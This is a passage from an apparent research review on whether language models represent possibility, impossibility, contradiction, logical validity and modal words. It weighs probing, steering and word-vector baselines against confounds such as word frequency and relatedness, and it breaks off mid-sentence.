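The Mandarin results give the representational accounts less support. When neither verb is related, average accuracy is only 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. The materials may partly explain this. Hanging a maths problem counts as possible but restraining one does not, and Chow and Phillips report no ratings to show that readers see the difference. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues did collect ratings for the English sentences, and people rated the violations significantly less plausible than the possible sentences.

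### The part that word frequency plays

The preference that remains after balancing relatedness could come from another surface property. To separate the possible causes, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression that uses the frequency, relatedness and typicality of the two critical words in each English pair to predict whether a model gets the pair right. They measured relatedness with Latent Semantic Analysis, which compares words by the documents they appear in, and typicality with people's plausibility ratings.

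All six predictors mattered. Models did better when the possible word was more frequent, related and typical, and worse when the impossible word was. The χ² statistic, which measures how much the fit worsens when a predictor is removed, was 394 for the possible word's frequency and 303 for the impossible word's, compared with 176 and 198 for relatedness and 129 and 127 for typicality. These numbers don't translate into percentage points of accuracy, but the effect of frequency was plainly not minor. The researchers call frequency a possible confound for future work to examine.

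Frequency is also hard to separate from relatedness. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that one measure of a word's similarity to its context, derived from a large collection of web pages, correlates with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69. Rare words may look less similar to everything because they occur in fewer contexts and researchers' estimates of their meaning are poorer. A measure derived from Wikipedia behaved differently, so the overlap depends on the measure. An experimenter who matches endings on one measure may therefore leave a difference on another.

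The regression leaves open the central question of whether models would still prefer the possible sentence if all six predictors were equal, because the tests that Michaelov and colleagues report concern only the predictors. Controlling for typicality adds a further problem. A guest who discovers a cure is odd, but people rate this as more typical than a stamp that does, so controlling for their ratings removes part of the difference that a representational account is meant to explain.

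### Larger models and longer training

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether relatedness matters less as models improve. They used Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released along with versions saved during training. Their test covered ten model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each at 20 points in training.

Training made every model worse at the comparison of "guest" with "medication". Scores were between 43 and 50 per cent before training, close to chance, and between 25 and 38 per cent at the end, with the smallest model at 30 and the largest at 29. When relatedness was balanced, scores in both comparisons rose with model size, from 56 per cent in the smallest model to 74 per cent in the largest. The larger models were therefore more sensitive to the violation, but they did not overcome a misleading cue.

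The trend is no better in other model families. The two first-generation Gemma models score 40 and 41 per cent on the misleading pairs, while the two second-generation models score 18 and 17. Yet the newer models make no errors in choosing "doctor" over "stamp". This fits Michaelov and colleagues' suggestion that models trained on more data may depend more on relatedness. The largest model they tested has 14 billion parameters, so they have not shown that the problem persists in today's largest systems.

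### What fixed word vectors can already do

These experiments concern probabilities, but the surface account also has to explain why researchers can find a direction for impossibility in activations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) offers a general explanation for such findings. Much of what researchers decode from language models is already present in static word vectors, which are lists of numbers summarising which other words a word tends to appear near. A word has the same static vector in every sentence, so "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

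Barenholtz took published studies that had decoded places, dates, pain and emotions from language models' activations. He replaced each activation with the average static vector of the words in the text, which discards word order and needs no language model. He used the original materials for three of the studies, and for emotion he used stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions.

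The case of pain is closest to the work on impossibility because both directions are differences between average activations. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) computed the pain direction from sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger" and controls such as "The footsteps behind me get closer". A direction's score is the chance that it ranks a random pain sentence above a random control, where 0.5 is guessing. The 25 language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on sentences not used to compute the direction. Averaged static vectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88, and a keyword-only baseline scored 0.73.

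The results for geography show that such a decoder may be using associations between words. Static vectors accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places, compared with about 87 per cent for activations from Llama 2. The vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western places are closer to those for names such as "Purdue" and "UCLA". A decoder can predict location from hundreds of associations like these without anything resembling a map.

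Lee's probe for incoherent statements beat classifiers that used only words or strings of characters, but this doesn't rule out an explanation in terms of word associations. In the pain study, the keyword baseline also fell well short, but static word vectors closed about half of the remaining gap. Unlike keyword counts, these vectors can connect words that never occur in the training sentences to similar words that do.

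Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot by itself distinguish a representation of a property from word associations. He does not conclude that language models lack models of the world, because they kept clear advantages over static vectors, sometimes large ones, and the static-vector results have no bearing on experiments that change activations and observe the output. He recommends that researchers report how well static vectors do on the same items, then ask whether the language model's advantage is one of degree or of kind.

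If static vectors contain the rough location of cities, one could reply to this argument that word statistics carry knowledge of geography. In addition to the fact that associations suffice, the surface account then needs cases in which the associations conflict with the facts and the model follows the associations.

### Applying the baseline to impossibility

Barenholtz did not test impossibility, but a little algebra shows what his baseline could and couldn't do. Let v(w) be the static vector of a word. If two sentences have n words each and differ only in the last, everything they share cancels when one average is subtracted from the other:

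$$s_{\text{fire}} - s_{\text{ice}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(v(\text{fire}) - v(\text{ice})\right)$$

Any fixed direction applied to these averages therefore compares only "fire" with "ice", so it ranks them the same way whether the sentence is about heating soup or chilling a drink. This baseline could still identify inconceivable sentences well, because many of those in Hu and colleagues' items end in abstract nouns. It should do worse when both endings are ordinary physical things.

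The baseline fails completely on sentences with the same words in a different order. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" have identical averages, so every comparison is a tie.

A better surface baseline could measure how similar the ending's vector is to the average vector of the words before it. This would capture relatedness, and it might separate "fire" from "ice" after "chilled a drink using". But it would choose wrongly on pairs in which the violation is the related ending. Reordered words and misleading relatedness are therefore good tests of whether activations contain more information than these baselines capture, and Lepori and colleagues have results for both.

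### Word identity in later layers

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that the influence of wording weakens in later layers but doesn't disappear. A signal taken from a late layer may therefore still reflect word cues. This conflicts with a common picture of language models, in which early layers handle words and later layers handle meaning.

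Rizwan and colleagues used sets of three sentences to test every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, and of two models trained specifically to represent the meaning of text. For example, the first sentence might be "The teacher bought the laptop", the second the paraphrase "The instructor purchased the computer", and the third "The teacher broke the laptop", which shares more words with the first but means something else. A layer passes if its representations of the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. Shared words caused errors throughout the layers. The specially trained models were nearly perfect when the third sentence named a different entity, but they struggled when it changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

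The researchers also trained probes to recover each word's identity from its activation. This was easy in early layers, hardest around the middle, and easier again in later layers. The middle layers were no better at representing meaning, so the loss of word identity there did not mark a switch from words to meaning.

On one of the two datasets that Rizwan and colleagues used, last-token activations were consistently more prone to errors from shared words than activations averaged over all tokens. The modal difference vectors come from the final full stop, where wording can therefore have a strong influence.

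But distance is a crude measure because it adds up the differences along every direction in the activation, often thousands of them, while a modal difference vector uses only one. Two sentences can be close overall because they share most of their words and still differ clearly along that one direction. The persistence of word identity makes it plausible that word cues contaminate the vectors but doesn't show that they do.

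### What the activations show on misleading pairs

Lepori and colleagues tested their vectors separately on the pairs where a model relying on word cues should fail. These are Kauf and colleagues' reordered sentences and Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' pairs with misleadingly related words, in which a traveler or a microscope funds the research.

The modal difference vectors reliably separated both kinds of pair. String probability was among the best methods on the reordered words, but it was "systematically misled" on the other kind, as Michaelov and colleagues had found.

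Michaelov and colleagues also tested all five of the larger models in the vector study. On the misleading pairs, the two Gemma 2 models scored 17 and 18 per cent, Llama 3.2 3B scored 30, and the two OLMo 2 models scored 35 and 39. The vectors succeed in these same models on the same kind of sentence, so the difference in results must come from what the researchers measured, not from a weaker model or an easier dataset.

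The reply is weaker because the principal components of Wikipedia sentences also did well on the misleading-relatedness pairs, although nobody chose those sentences with possibility in mind. Lepori and colleagues did select the component that best sorted Hu and colleagues' items, but they had only three to choose from at each layer. If a direction this general can separate the pairs, success on them is weak evidence that a model represents modal categories.

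The way the pairs are built may explain this. In every pair, the improbable sentence ends with a noun for a person and the violation ends with a noun for a thing, with the full stop right after. A direction that recorded only whether the last noun refers to a person would get every pair right. A scale running from people through objects to abstractions would also sort many of the original items, which contrast "snow" with "yesterday". No one has shown that the successful component is such a scale, but this would fit the result on the reordered words, where the nonsensical sentence is the one that ends in "teacher" and principal components were not among the best methods.

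This suspicion can't apply to everything the vectors do. A vector that recorded only the kind of noun at the end of a sentence would rank "The laptop bought the teacher" above "The teacher bought the laptop." The vector that sorts these pairs must reflect which noun names the buyer, and neither an average of static vectors nor the relatedness of the last word can provide that information.

But the reordered words test the vector between probable and inconceivable sentences, while the microscope pairs test the one between improbable and inconceivable sentences. The second vector could depend on the kind of noun even if the first doesn't. Applying it to the reordered words would help show whether it does. No pair in either set describes an event that breaks a law of nature, so the reply supports only the vectors for inconceivable sentences. The surface account could still explain the vector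 that separates fire from snow.

### Why a wrong prediction doesn't show ignorance

The failure of string probability can still seem to count against the representational accounts. If a model encodes that brakes don't issue parking tickets, one might expect it to give "brake" a low probability. But a left-to-right model computes that probability before it has read the word. Write c for "The car was given a parking ticket by the". Then

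$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \log P(c) + \log P(\text{brake} \mid c) + \log P(\text{.} \mid c,\ \text{brake})$$

The first term is the same for "explorer", and the second depends only on activations up to "the". Only the third, the probability of the full stop, can reflect anything the model computes after processing "brake". Lepori and colleagues use the activation at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. String probability therefore mostly reflects the model's predictions, while the modal difference vector can reflect how the model represents a sentence it has already processed. Metusalem and colleagues' results show that prediction and the representation of a completed sentence can differ in people. Their readers were readier for "painting" than for "toothbrush" after "waiting in a long", although neither word makes sense there.

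The second term also covers more than the sentence being tested. "By the brake" could continue with "inspector" or "manufacturer", and a good predictor should allow for that. Michaelov and colleagues add a full stop to rule out such readings, but the stop affects only the last term. The probability the model assigns to "brake" still includes every way the sentence could continue.

The predictions can still cause harm, because a model writes text by choosing words from these probabilities and so can produce the brake sentence whatever its activations encode at the full stop. The finding that relatedness can outweigh possibility in prediction therefore stands. But it doesn't imply that models rely on such cues instead of knowledge of the world, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest they may, because a model could have the knowledge and still give relatedness more weight when it predicts the next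 word.

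## The case that models register logical form

Word cues help least when a sentence is impossible because of its structure. One of the statements Lee gave Gemma 3 describes an object as "entirely red and not red" at a single moment and in a single respect. Its coherent counterpart is "The object is red on one side and not red on the other." Both sentences contain "red" and "not red", and neither contains a word that is out of place the way "fire" is after "chilled a drink using". To recognise that only the first is a contradiction, a model has to work out whether each sentence affirms and denies the same thing of the same part of the object.

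The first sentence would still be impossible with made-up words in place of "object" and "red", so someone who knew nothing about colours could reject it, whereas rejecting the sentence about fire takes knowledge of the world. "Some bachelor is married" falls in between, because rejecting it takes knowledge of what "bachelor" means, which a model might learn from the words that tend to appear near it. Contradictions like the one about red are therefore the cleanest test of the logical-form account.

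### A signal that something is wrong

Lee's probe separated 68 incoherent statements from the coherent ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Only 24 of the 68 were contradictions, and these came from just six of the 17 cases. Another 32 were paradoxes, and 12 were puzzles such as whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every plank. The ship puzzle doesn't describe anything impossible. A shared logical form therefore can't be what sets all 68 statements apart from the coherent ones.

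Gemma itself gave exactly the right label to 55 per cent of the statements. It labelled 31 of the 32 paradoxes correctly, but only because it called most statements paradoxes. Counting only whether it judged each statement coherent or incoherent, it was right about 93 per cent of the incoherent statements and 41 per cent of the coherent ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.67. The activations separated coherent from incoherent statements better than Gemma's answers did, although the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples.

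Some of the model's mistakes are more reasonable than one would expect from the score. One paradox describes a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. If the barber is a villager, he shaves himself exactly when he doesn't, so no such barber can exist. The description is a contradiction by the usual definition, and Lee's distinction between the two labels depends partly on how a contradiction arises.

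Lee also looked for more specific signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. No feature clearly picked out contradictions. The two that Lee singled out for contradictions were active on nearly every prompt, though more strongly on contradictions. One feature fired only on paradoxes, but on just three of them (9 per cent).

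The probe's success is also hard to interpret because the controls were the only coherent statements. The puzzling statements often sound like philosophy ("in the same geometric respect"), while the controls describe ordinary scenes, such as someone repainting a ship's planks. A probe could do well by responding to this difference in tone, without registering any inconsistency. The poor scores of the word-based classifiers don't rule this out, because tone needn't depend on particular words.

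Such confounds can account for even a perfect result. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but that differences in task format explained all of it. Lee could separate contradiction from oddness by adding cases that begin with an odd but coherent statement and use a contradiction as the control. For now, Lee's study is better evidence of a general signal that something is wrong than of a signal specific to contradiction.

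### Problems without an answer

Mathematics and programming have explicit rules about what is impossible. The cotangent of an angle is its cosine divided by its sine, and the sine of −540° is zero because −540 is a multiple of 180. So cot(−540°) requires dividing by zero, and it would be undefined even if the laws of nature were different. Models often give a value anyway, such as 0.

In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested whether models register such problems before they begin to answer. They wrote 800 pairs of prompts for mathematics and 800 for Python code, each pairing an answerable prompt with one that breaks a rule. For example, the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` checks whether a number starts with a certain character, but this check works only on text. Hu and colleagues compared inconceivable sentences to this sort of type error.

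For each of eleven models, Du and Hu recorded activations before the first word of the answer. They removed the 100 directions along which answerable prompts varied most, since these mainly reflect topic and phrasing. They then took the difference between the average activations for impossible and answerable prompts. Along this direction, a random impossible prompt scored higher than a random answerable one 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The lowest average for any model and subject was 84 per cent. Without removing the 100 directions, the overall average was still 91 per cent.

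Difficulty doesn't explain the result, because the method separated hard from easy problems much less well than impossible from answerable ones (0.61 against 0.96 on the same scale). Training to follow instructions doesn't explain it either, since the direction worked at least as well in six models without such training. Du and Hu also rule out prompt length, but they don't list vocabulary among the alternatives. A model could identify some impossible problems from their symbols, such as a zero after a division sign or a minus sign under a square root. This is less plausible for −540°, which a model has to recognise as a multiple of 180.

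Du and Hu then steered four of the models by adding the direction to their activations as they wrote their answers. Adding it made Mistral 7B treat answerable code prompts as invalid 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it on impossible prompts whose flaw the model had noticed made the model answer them 44 points more often. Results were less consistent in the other models. Across all four, the effect reached 30 points in 10 of the 16 tests on mathematics and code.

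This evidence is stronger than Lee's because the prompts come in matched pairs and the direction affects what the model writes. But the impossibility isn't purely formal, since the form of "cot(−540°)" doesn't show that it has no value, and a model needs to have learned how cotangents work. The result therefore fits a broad version of the logical-form account, one that counts definitions and the types of a formal system as structure.

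### Contradictions that models fail to report

Many small models don't report contradictions when asked, although one might expect a model that registers a contradiction to report it. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave 18 models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters a premise and a second statement, and asked whether the premise entailed or contradicted the statement. "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice", assuming that nobody marries themselves. Seven models never identified a contradiction, five more identified less than 1 per cent of them, and only two identified at least half. Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" every time, so it was nearly perfect on the entailments and missed all 4,957 contradictions.

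Over 2,000 of those 4,957 items are not contradictions. They pair "A is next to B. B is next to C" with "A is next to C", which doesn't follow but could well be true, as when three people sit at a round table. The correct verdict would be "neither", but the models didn't have that option. The models did fail on the marriage items, which are contradictions because Alice can't be her own wife.

Models fail in the same way on longer arguments. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to notice a contradiction inserted before or after a chain of inferences. All five instruction-tuned models scored zero, apparently because they just completed the chain. Two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, failed almost completely. Models trained to reason at length did better, though none reached the study's threshold of 95 per cent. The failure therefore depends heavily on training,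 not only on size.

A wrong answer doesn't show that the activations lack the information, as Du and Hu's results illustrate. Yuan and Vlachos trained probes to separate the items a model got right from those it got wrong. For Llama 3.2 1B, this is almost the same as separating entailments from contradictions, and in the early layers the probes were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But the contradictions came from different templates. For example, only the marriage items name the same person twice in the second statement. The probes could have used such differences without detecting any inconsistency.

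### Validity as a kind of impossibility

Research on logical arguments offers another test of the account. An argument is *valid* when its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. With premises P₁ and P₂ and conclusion C, we can write this as

$$\neg\Diamond(P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge \neg C)$$

By the duality between possibility and necessity, this is the same as

$$\Box\big((P_1 \wedge P_2) \rightarrow C\big)$$

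Judging an argument valid means judging that, necessarily, the conclusion is true if the premises are. Experiments on validity are among the few that bear on necessity, even when the arguments contain no modal words such as "must".

The conclusion of a valid argument can be absurd. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give this example of a syllogism, an argument with two premises that relates three terms:

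- All canines are cats.
- All canines are dogs.
- Therefore, some dogs are cats.

If both premises are true, any canine is a cat by the first and a dog by the second, so some dogs are cats. Anyone who accepts the premises but denies the conclusion contradicts themselves, because they have to say that this canine both is and isn't a cat. The proof assumes that there is at least one canine, and Bertolazzi and colleagues make the same assumption for every term. If there were no canines, both premises would be trivially true and the conclusion could be false.

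The argument is valid although its first premise and conclusion are false, and it would remain valid if we replaced the animal names with made-up words. "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the premises don't connect dogs with canines. A model that registers logical form should accept the first argument and reject the second.

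### How much form and content matter

People often accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and reject a valid one when they don't. Psychologists call this a *content effect*. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten models for it, from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms, half with conclusions that are true in the real world ("plausible") and half with false conclusions ("implausible").

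They score the content effect by how much accuracy improves when the content favours the correct answer. Let A be accuracy on one of the four groups of arguments. Then

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\big]$$

A score of 0 means plausibility has no effect on judgments of validity, and a score of 1 means it determines them. When Qwen 2.5 32B answered without reasoning first, its accuracies, in the order of the formula, were 100, 61, 98 and 67.5 per cent, which gives a score of about 0.35.

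The same accuracies also reveal how much form mattered. They imply that the model answered "valid" this often:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 32.5% | 2% |

Going down a column changes only the form of the argument, and going across a row changes only the content. Changing the form shifts the share of "valid" answers by 63 points on average, and changing the content shifts it by 35. By a similar calculation, form also has the larger effect in the other nine models, though only narrowly in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 51 points against 42. When Qwen 2.5 32B reasoned step by step before answering, the effect of form rose to 89 points and the effect of content fell to 9 or 10. So even the most biased of these models respond to more than the believability of the conclusion.

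A model might still achieve some of this without following the arguments. There are 64 ways to combine two syllogistic premises, of which 27 support a conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues took their valid arguments from those 27 and their invalid ones from the other 37, so the premises alone determine the right answer. The quantifiers in the premises ("all", "some", "no" and "some … not") are often enough to predict it. A "no" premise combined with an "all" or a "some" premise always supports a conclusion, and two "no" premises never do. Someone who looked only at which two quantifiers occur, ignoring how the terms are arranged, could get 55 of the 64 combinations right (86 per cent).

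Without step-by-step reasoning, the ten models scored between 76 and 91 per cent. Most of these scores are no higher than the quantifier shortcut would achieve. The shortcut uses part of an argument's logical form, but it is also a word cue, because it depends on whether words like "no" and "some" appear. With step-by-step reasoning, all ten models scored between 89 and 98 per cent, which is more than the shortcut can explain. The case for sensitivity to form is therefore stronger when models reason before they answer.

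### Validity and plausibility as directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspected that models confuse validity with plausibility because they represent the two similarly. To test this, they gave the models a second task, judging the truth of 1,056 statements without premises, such as "All evergreens are pines." In both tasks, they recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. They subtracted the average activation for "invalid" answers from the average for "valid" answers to get a validity vector, and did the same with "false" and "true" to get a plausibility vector. They grouped the activations by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, to capture what the model treats as valid or true.

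Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the vectors' similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 14B, the cosine averaged between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the layers where the vectors worked well for steering. For comparison, they also computed vectors for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is more general than another. The cosines of these vectors with the validity vector were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap isn't common to all yes-or-no questions.

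A cosine of 0.64 leaves room for the validity and plausibility vectors to differ. About 41 per cent of the validity vector's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the plausibility vector, and the remaining 59 per cent is perpendicular to it. These percentages shouldn't be read as shares of meaning, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), a study of probes for true and false statements, found that the ordinary cosine accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how well a probe for one kind of statement worked on another, while a version weighted by how much the activations vary accounted for 98 per cent.

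The overlap helps to predict the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, and found that an increase of 0.1 in the cosine was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (P = 0.017). Asking for an immediate answer instead of step-by-step reasoning raised the content effect by 0.188, but the overlap did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prompt. According to the regression, the cosine would have had to change by 0.34 to produce an effect of that size. Step-by-step reasoning must therefore reduce the content effect mainly in some way other than by changing the overlap.

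In the most striking result, Bertolazzi and colleagues steered the models by adding or subtracting a vector to push each answer towards its opposite. In late layers, the validity vector reversed nearly all judgments of validity, and the plausibility vector reversed nearly all judgments of truth. Each vector also reversed answers on the other task. In nine of the ten models, a vector from one task reversed more than three-quarters of the answers in the other in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen 3 4B, it reversed about half.

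### Concepts or verdicts

It is less clear that the vectors represent validity and plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues took them from the point just before the model answered and grouped them by the answer, so they may partly represent preparation to output "valid" or "true". Both words express approval, and the model might prepare to output them in similar ways. Adding either vector would then push the model towards approval in both tasks, even if the model represents validity and plausibility differently. The comparison vectors can't rule this out, because calling one term more general than another doesn't express approval, and calling a request harmless expresses at most a different kind of approval.

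Yuan and Vlachos show that such a vector can be misleading. They built one from the difference between Llama 3.2 1B's successes and failures. When they added it in a late layer on the items the model had been getting wrong, the model identified every contradiction. But when they added the same vector on 500 entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the model now called 298 of them contradictions. Raising the score of the word "contradiction" had the same effect. Adding the vector only at the final label was enough to produce the apparent improvement, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had no effect.

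Yuan and Vlachos studied another task and built their vector differently, so this doesn't show that the validity vectors are equally empty. But Bertolazzi and colleagues' vectors also worked in late layers and barely at all in early ones, as one would expect if they acted on the choice of answer. An experiment could test this by having the model answer "A" or "B" and swapping the meanings of the letters in half of the prompts. Any tendency to favor a particular answer would then cancel out of the average, and any remaining overlap would be better evidence that the model confuses the two concepts.

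### What the overlap means for the account

The content effect is a problem for the view that models have a purely formal signal for validity. Whether dogs can be cats is irrelevant to whether an argument is valid, yet it affected the judgments of all ten models when they answered immediately. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that training texts contain few valid arguments with false premises. A model trained on such texts could predict them well while treating validity and truth as nearly the same thing.

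A purely content-based signal fits the results no better, because form had the larger effect in every model. One of Bertolazzi and colleagues' interventions also indicates that the two influences can be separated. They subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the models' activations while the models judged validity. In Qwen 2.5 32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07, at a layer they had chosen because the intervention worked well there.

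Because this vector averages over all the answers in each task, it depends much less on the difference between "valid" and "invalid". It may instead indicate which question the model is supposed to answer. On this interpretation, part of the content effect arises because the model sometimes assesses whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows. The intervention spread the errors more evenly between arguments whose content favoured the correct answer and arguments whose content favoured the wrong one, but overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent.

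Ying and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and separate signals in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about the world and logical statements such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. After removing the directions the kinds shared, the researchers still found directions that separated true from false logical statements but barely worked on the other kinds. Since another language model wrote the statements, these directions may partly reflect how that model tends to phrase false logical claims. They also concern falsehood, which a model might not distinguish from impossibility.

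Models therefore seem to register some logical structure, often mixed with judgments about content. None of these studies tested the modal difference vectors on contradictions or invalid arguments, so it is unknown whether the signal for impossible events is related to the signals for broken logical rules.

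## How models handle must, might and cannot

Words like "must" and "cannot" are the most direct way to express necessity and impossibility in English, as in "It must be raining" or "Fire cannot chill a drink". The experiments on the four modal categories used plain descriptions of events instead. A signal for "must" may not be a signal for necessity, because a model could respond to "must" as it does to any other common word, and because "must" has several meanings.

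### Force and flavour

Linguists describe modal words along two dimensions, force and flavour. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, illustrate them with short scenes. A friend comes in shaking a wet umbrella, and you say, "It must be raining." A homework sheet includes the rule "You must upload your homework as a PDF." Both sentences have strong *force*, because they claim necessity, while "may" and "might" have weak force and claim only possibility. If D is the set of possible worlds under consideration, "must p" means that p holds in all of D, "might p" that it holds somewhere in D, and "cannot p" that it holds nowhere in D. The *flavour* of a modal determines which worlds are in D:

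| Flavour | Worlds in D | "Must" | "May" or "can" | "Can't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | those the evidence leaves open | It must be raining | It may be raining | It can't be raining |
| Deontic | those in which people follow the rules | You must upload your homework as a PDF | You may have a cookie | You can't park here |
| Circumstantial | those the circumstances allow | A drink must warm up over a fire | A drink can cool in snow | Fire can't chill a drink |

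Only the circumstantial flavour of modality covers the impossibility of chilling a drink using fire. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report estimates from an English corpus in which circumstances account for about 47 per cent of strong modal uses, rules for 38 per cent and evidence for 15 per cent. A model that has learned how English speakers use "must" has therefore learned a lot about rules.

Flavour also affects what follows from a sentence. If the laws of nature require a drink to warm up over a fire, it does warm up. But the rule about homework can be in force while half the class breaks it, because the actual world needn't be one in which everyone follows the rules. Flavour affects the scope of negation too. "You may not have a cookie" denies permission, so it means ¬◇p, while "It may not be raining" leaves both possibilities open, so it means ◇¬p.

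Each English modal has a fixed force, but its flavour usually depends on context. Some languages do the reverse. In St'át'imcets, a language of British Columbia, the word *k'a* is always epistemic but can mean either "must" or "maybe". English is an awkward language for studying how models represent force, because a direction that separates "must" from "might" could represent the difference between necessity and possibility, or just the difference between two words.

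### Responding to the word alone

A signal can most easily track the modal word itself, which may also differ in formality from other words with the same meaning. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted modal words in human and AI-generated texts. The AI-generated texts had fewer instances of "should", "have to" and "can't", but as many or more of "must" and "cannot", which suit formal prose. The study didn't sort the words by meaning, so its results concern style. They still suggest a confound for research on activations, because a direction computed from sentences with "cannot" might partly represent formal writing, even though "can't" means the same thing.

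A signal for the sense of a modal would have to distinguish the "must" in the umbrella example from the "must" in the homework example. A signal for its logical consequences would have to treat "must not" and "cannot" alike where they mean the same thing. Researchers have studied sense by looking at activations, but they have studied logical consequences almost entirely through models' answers.

### Telling the senses apart

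"Alex must be at school" can express an obligation or a guess. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models represent "must" and "may" differently in the *epistemic* sense (the guess) and the *root* sense, which covers permission, obligation and ability. Three of the models were GPT-2, RoBERTa and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The other four were small versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa that earlier researchers had trained on about five million words of either speech to children or Wikipedia text.

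For each sense of each word, Başar and colleagues averaged the activations at the modal in labelled sentences to get a prototype. They then assigned each new instance to the sense whose prototype had the higher cosine similarity to it. They used four datasets:

- EPOS, with 2,063 sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, labelled automatically;
- 160 items that psycholinguists had written with a disambiguating context and checked with 25 adults;
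- 328 utterances from recordings of mothers and young children;
- the same utterances with up to five preceding ones from adults.

The table gives the accuracy for "must" on the first two. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | EPOS, root | EPOS, epistemic | With written context, root | With written context, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95% | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 99% | 8% | 97% | 97% |
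| Pythia 6.9B | 98% | 19% | 93% | 93% |
| Small RoBERTa, speech to children | 70% | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| Small GPT-2, speech to children | 79% | 74% | 68% | 60% |

GPT-2's two scores on EPOS average 53.5 per cent, so it barely separated the senses. It treated nearly every "must" as root and nearly every "may" as epistemic. These are the more common senses in written American English, where earlier counts put "must" at 84 per cent root and "may" at 83 per cent epistemic. Başar and colleagues conclude that such models fall back on the dominant sense when the context doesn't show which one is meant. The balance of senses in EPOS can't explain the result for "must", since most instances of it there are epistemic. But the researchers inferred the frequencies in the training data from other corpora rather than measuring them.

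RoBERTa did better on EPOS, probably because it uses context from both directions. In "must be" and "may have", the word after the modal is a strong hint, but a left-to-right model computes the modal's activation without it. On the recordings, adding the preceding utterances raised GPT-2's accuracy on epistemic "must" from 26 to 75 per cent but lowered its accuracy on root "must" from 80 to 69.

The high scores with a written context are weaker evidence about modal senses than they appear. The two items in each pair share the clause containing the modal but differ in the context sentence and main verb before it. GPT-2 has already processed those differences when it reaches "must", so its representation of the word could carry information about the topic, and the prototypes could simply separate talk about rules from talk about guesses. A simple control would apply the same method to the word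 "that", which introduces the clause. If "that" could be classified equally well, the high scores for "must" would be little evidence that GPT-2 distinguishes modal senses.

The experiment also does not test how models represent force, because each comparison is between two uses of the same word. The two senses of "must" are equally strong, so a model could separate them perfectly without representing what makes either a claim of necessity.

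### Drawing the consequences

A model that understands "must" should correctly judge what follows from it. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models whether one could infer a conclusion from given premises. They wrote 20 versions of each inference with ordinary words and 20 with invented ones, such as "the flugel was blimmed". The models' answers to the two sets correlated at 0.85, so they depended much more on the pattern of the inference than on its topic.

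Most of the models handled the duality between possibility and necessity well. They inferred "It's not the case that Mary must have been at the wedding" from "Mary might not have been at the wedding", and the other way round. Other simple inferences defeated almost all of them. Suppose the keys are either upstairs or downstairs and you don't know which. Then D contains a world with the keys upstairs and a world with the keys downstairs. In this situation,

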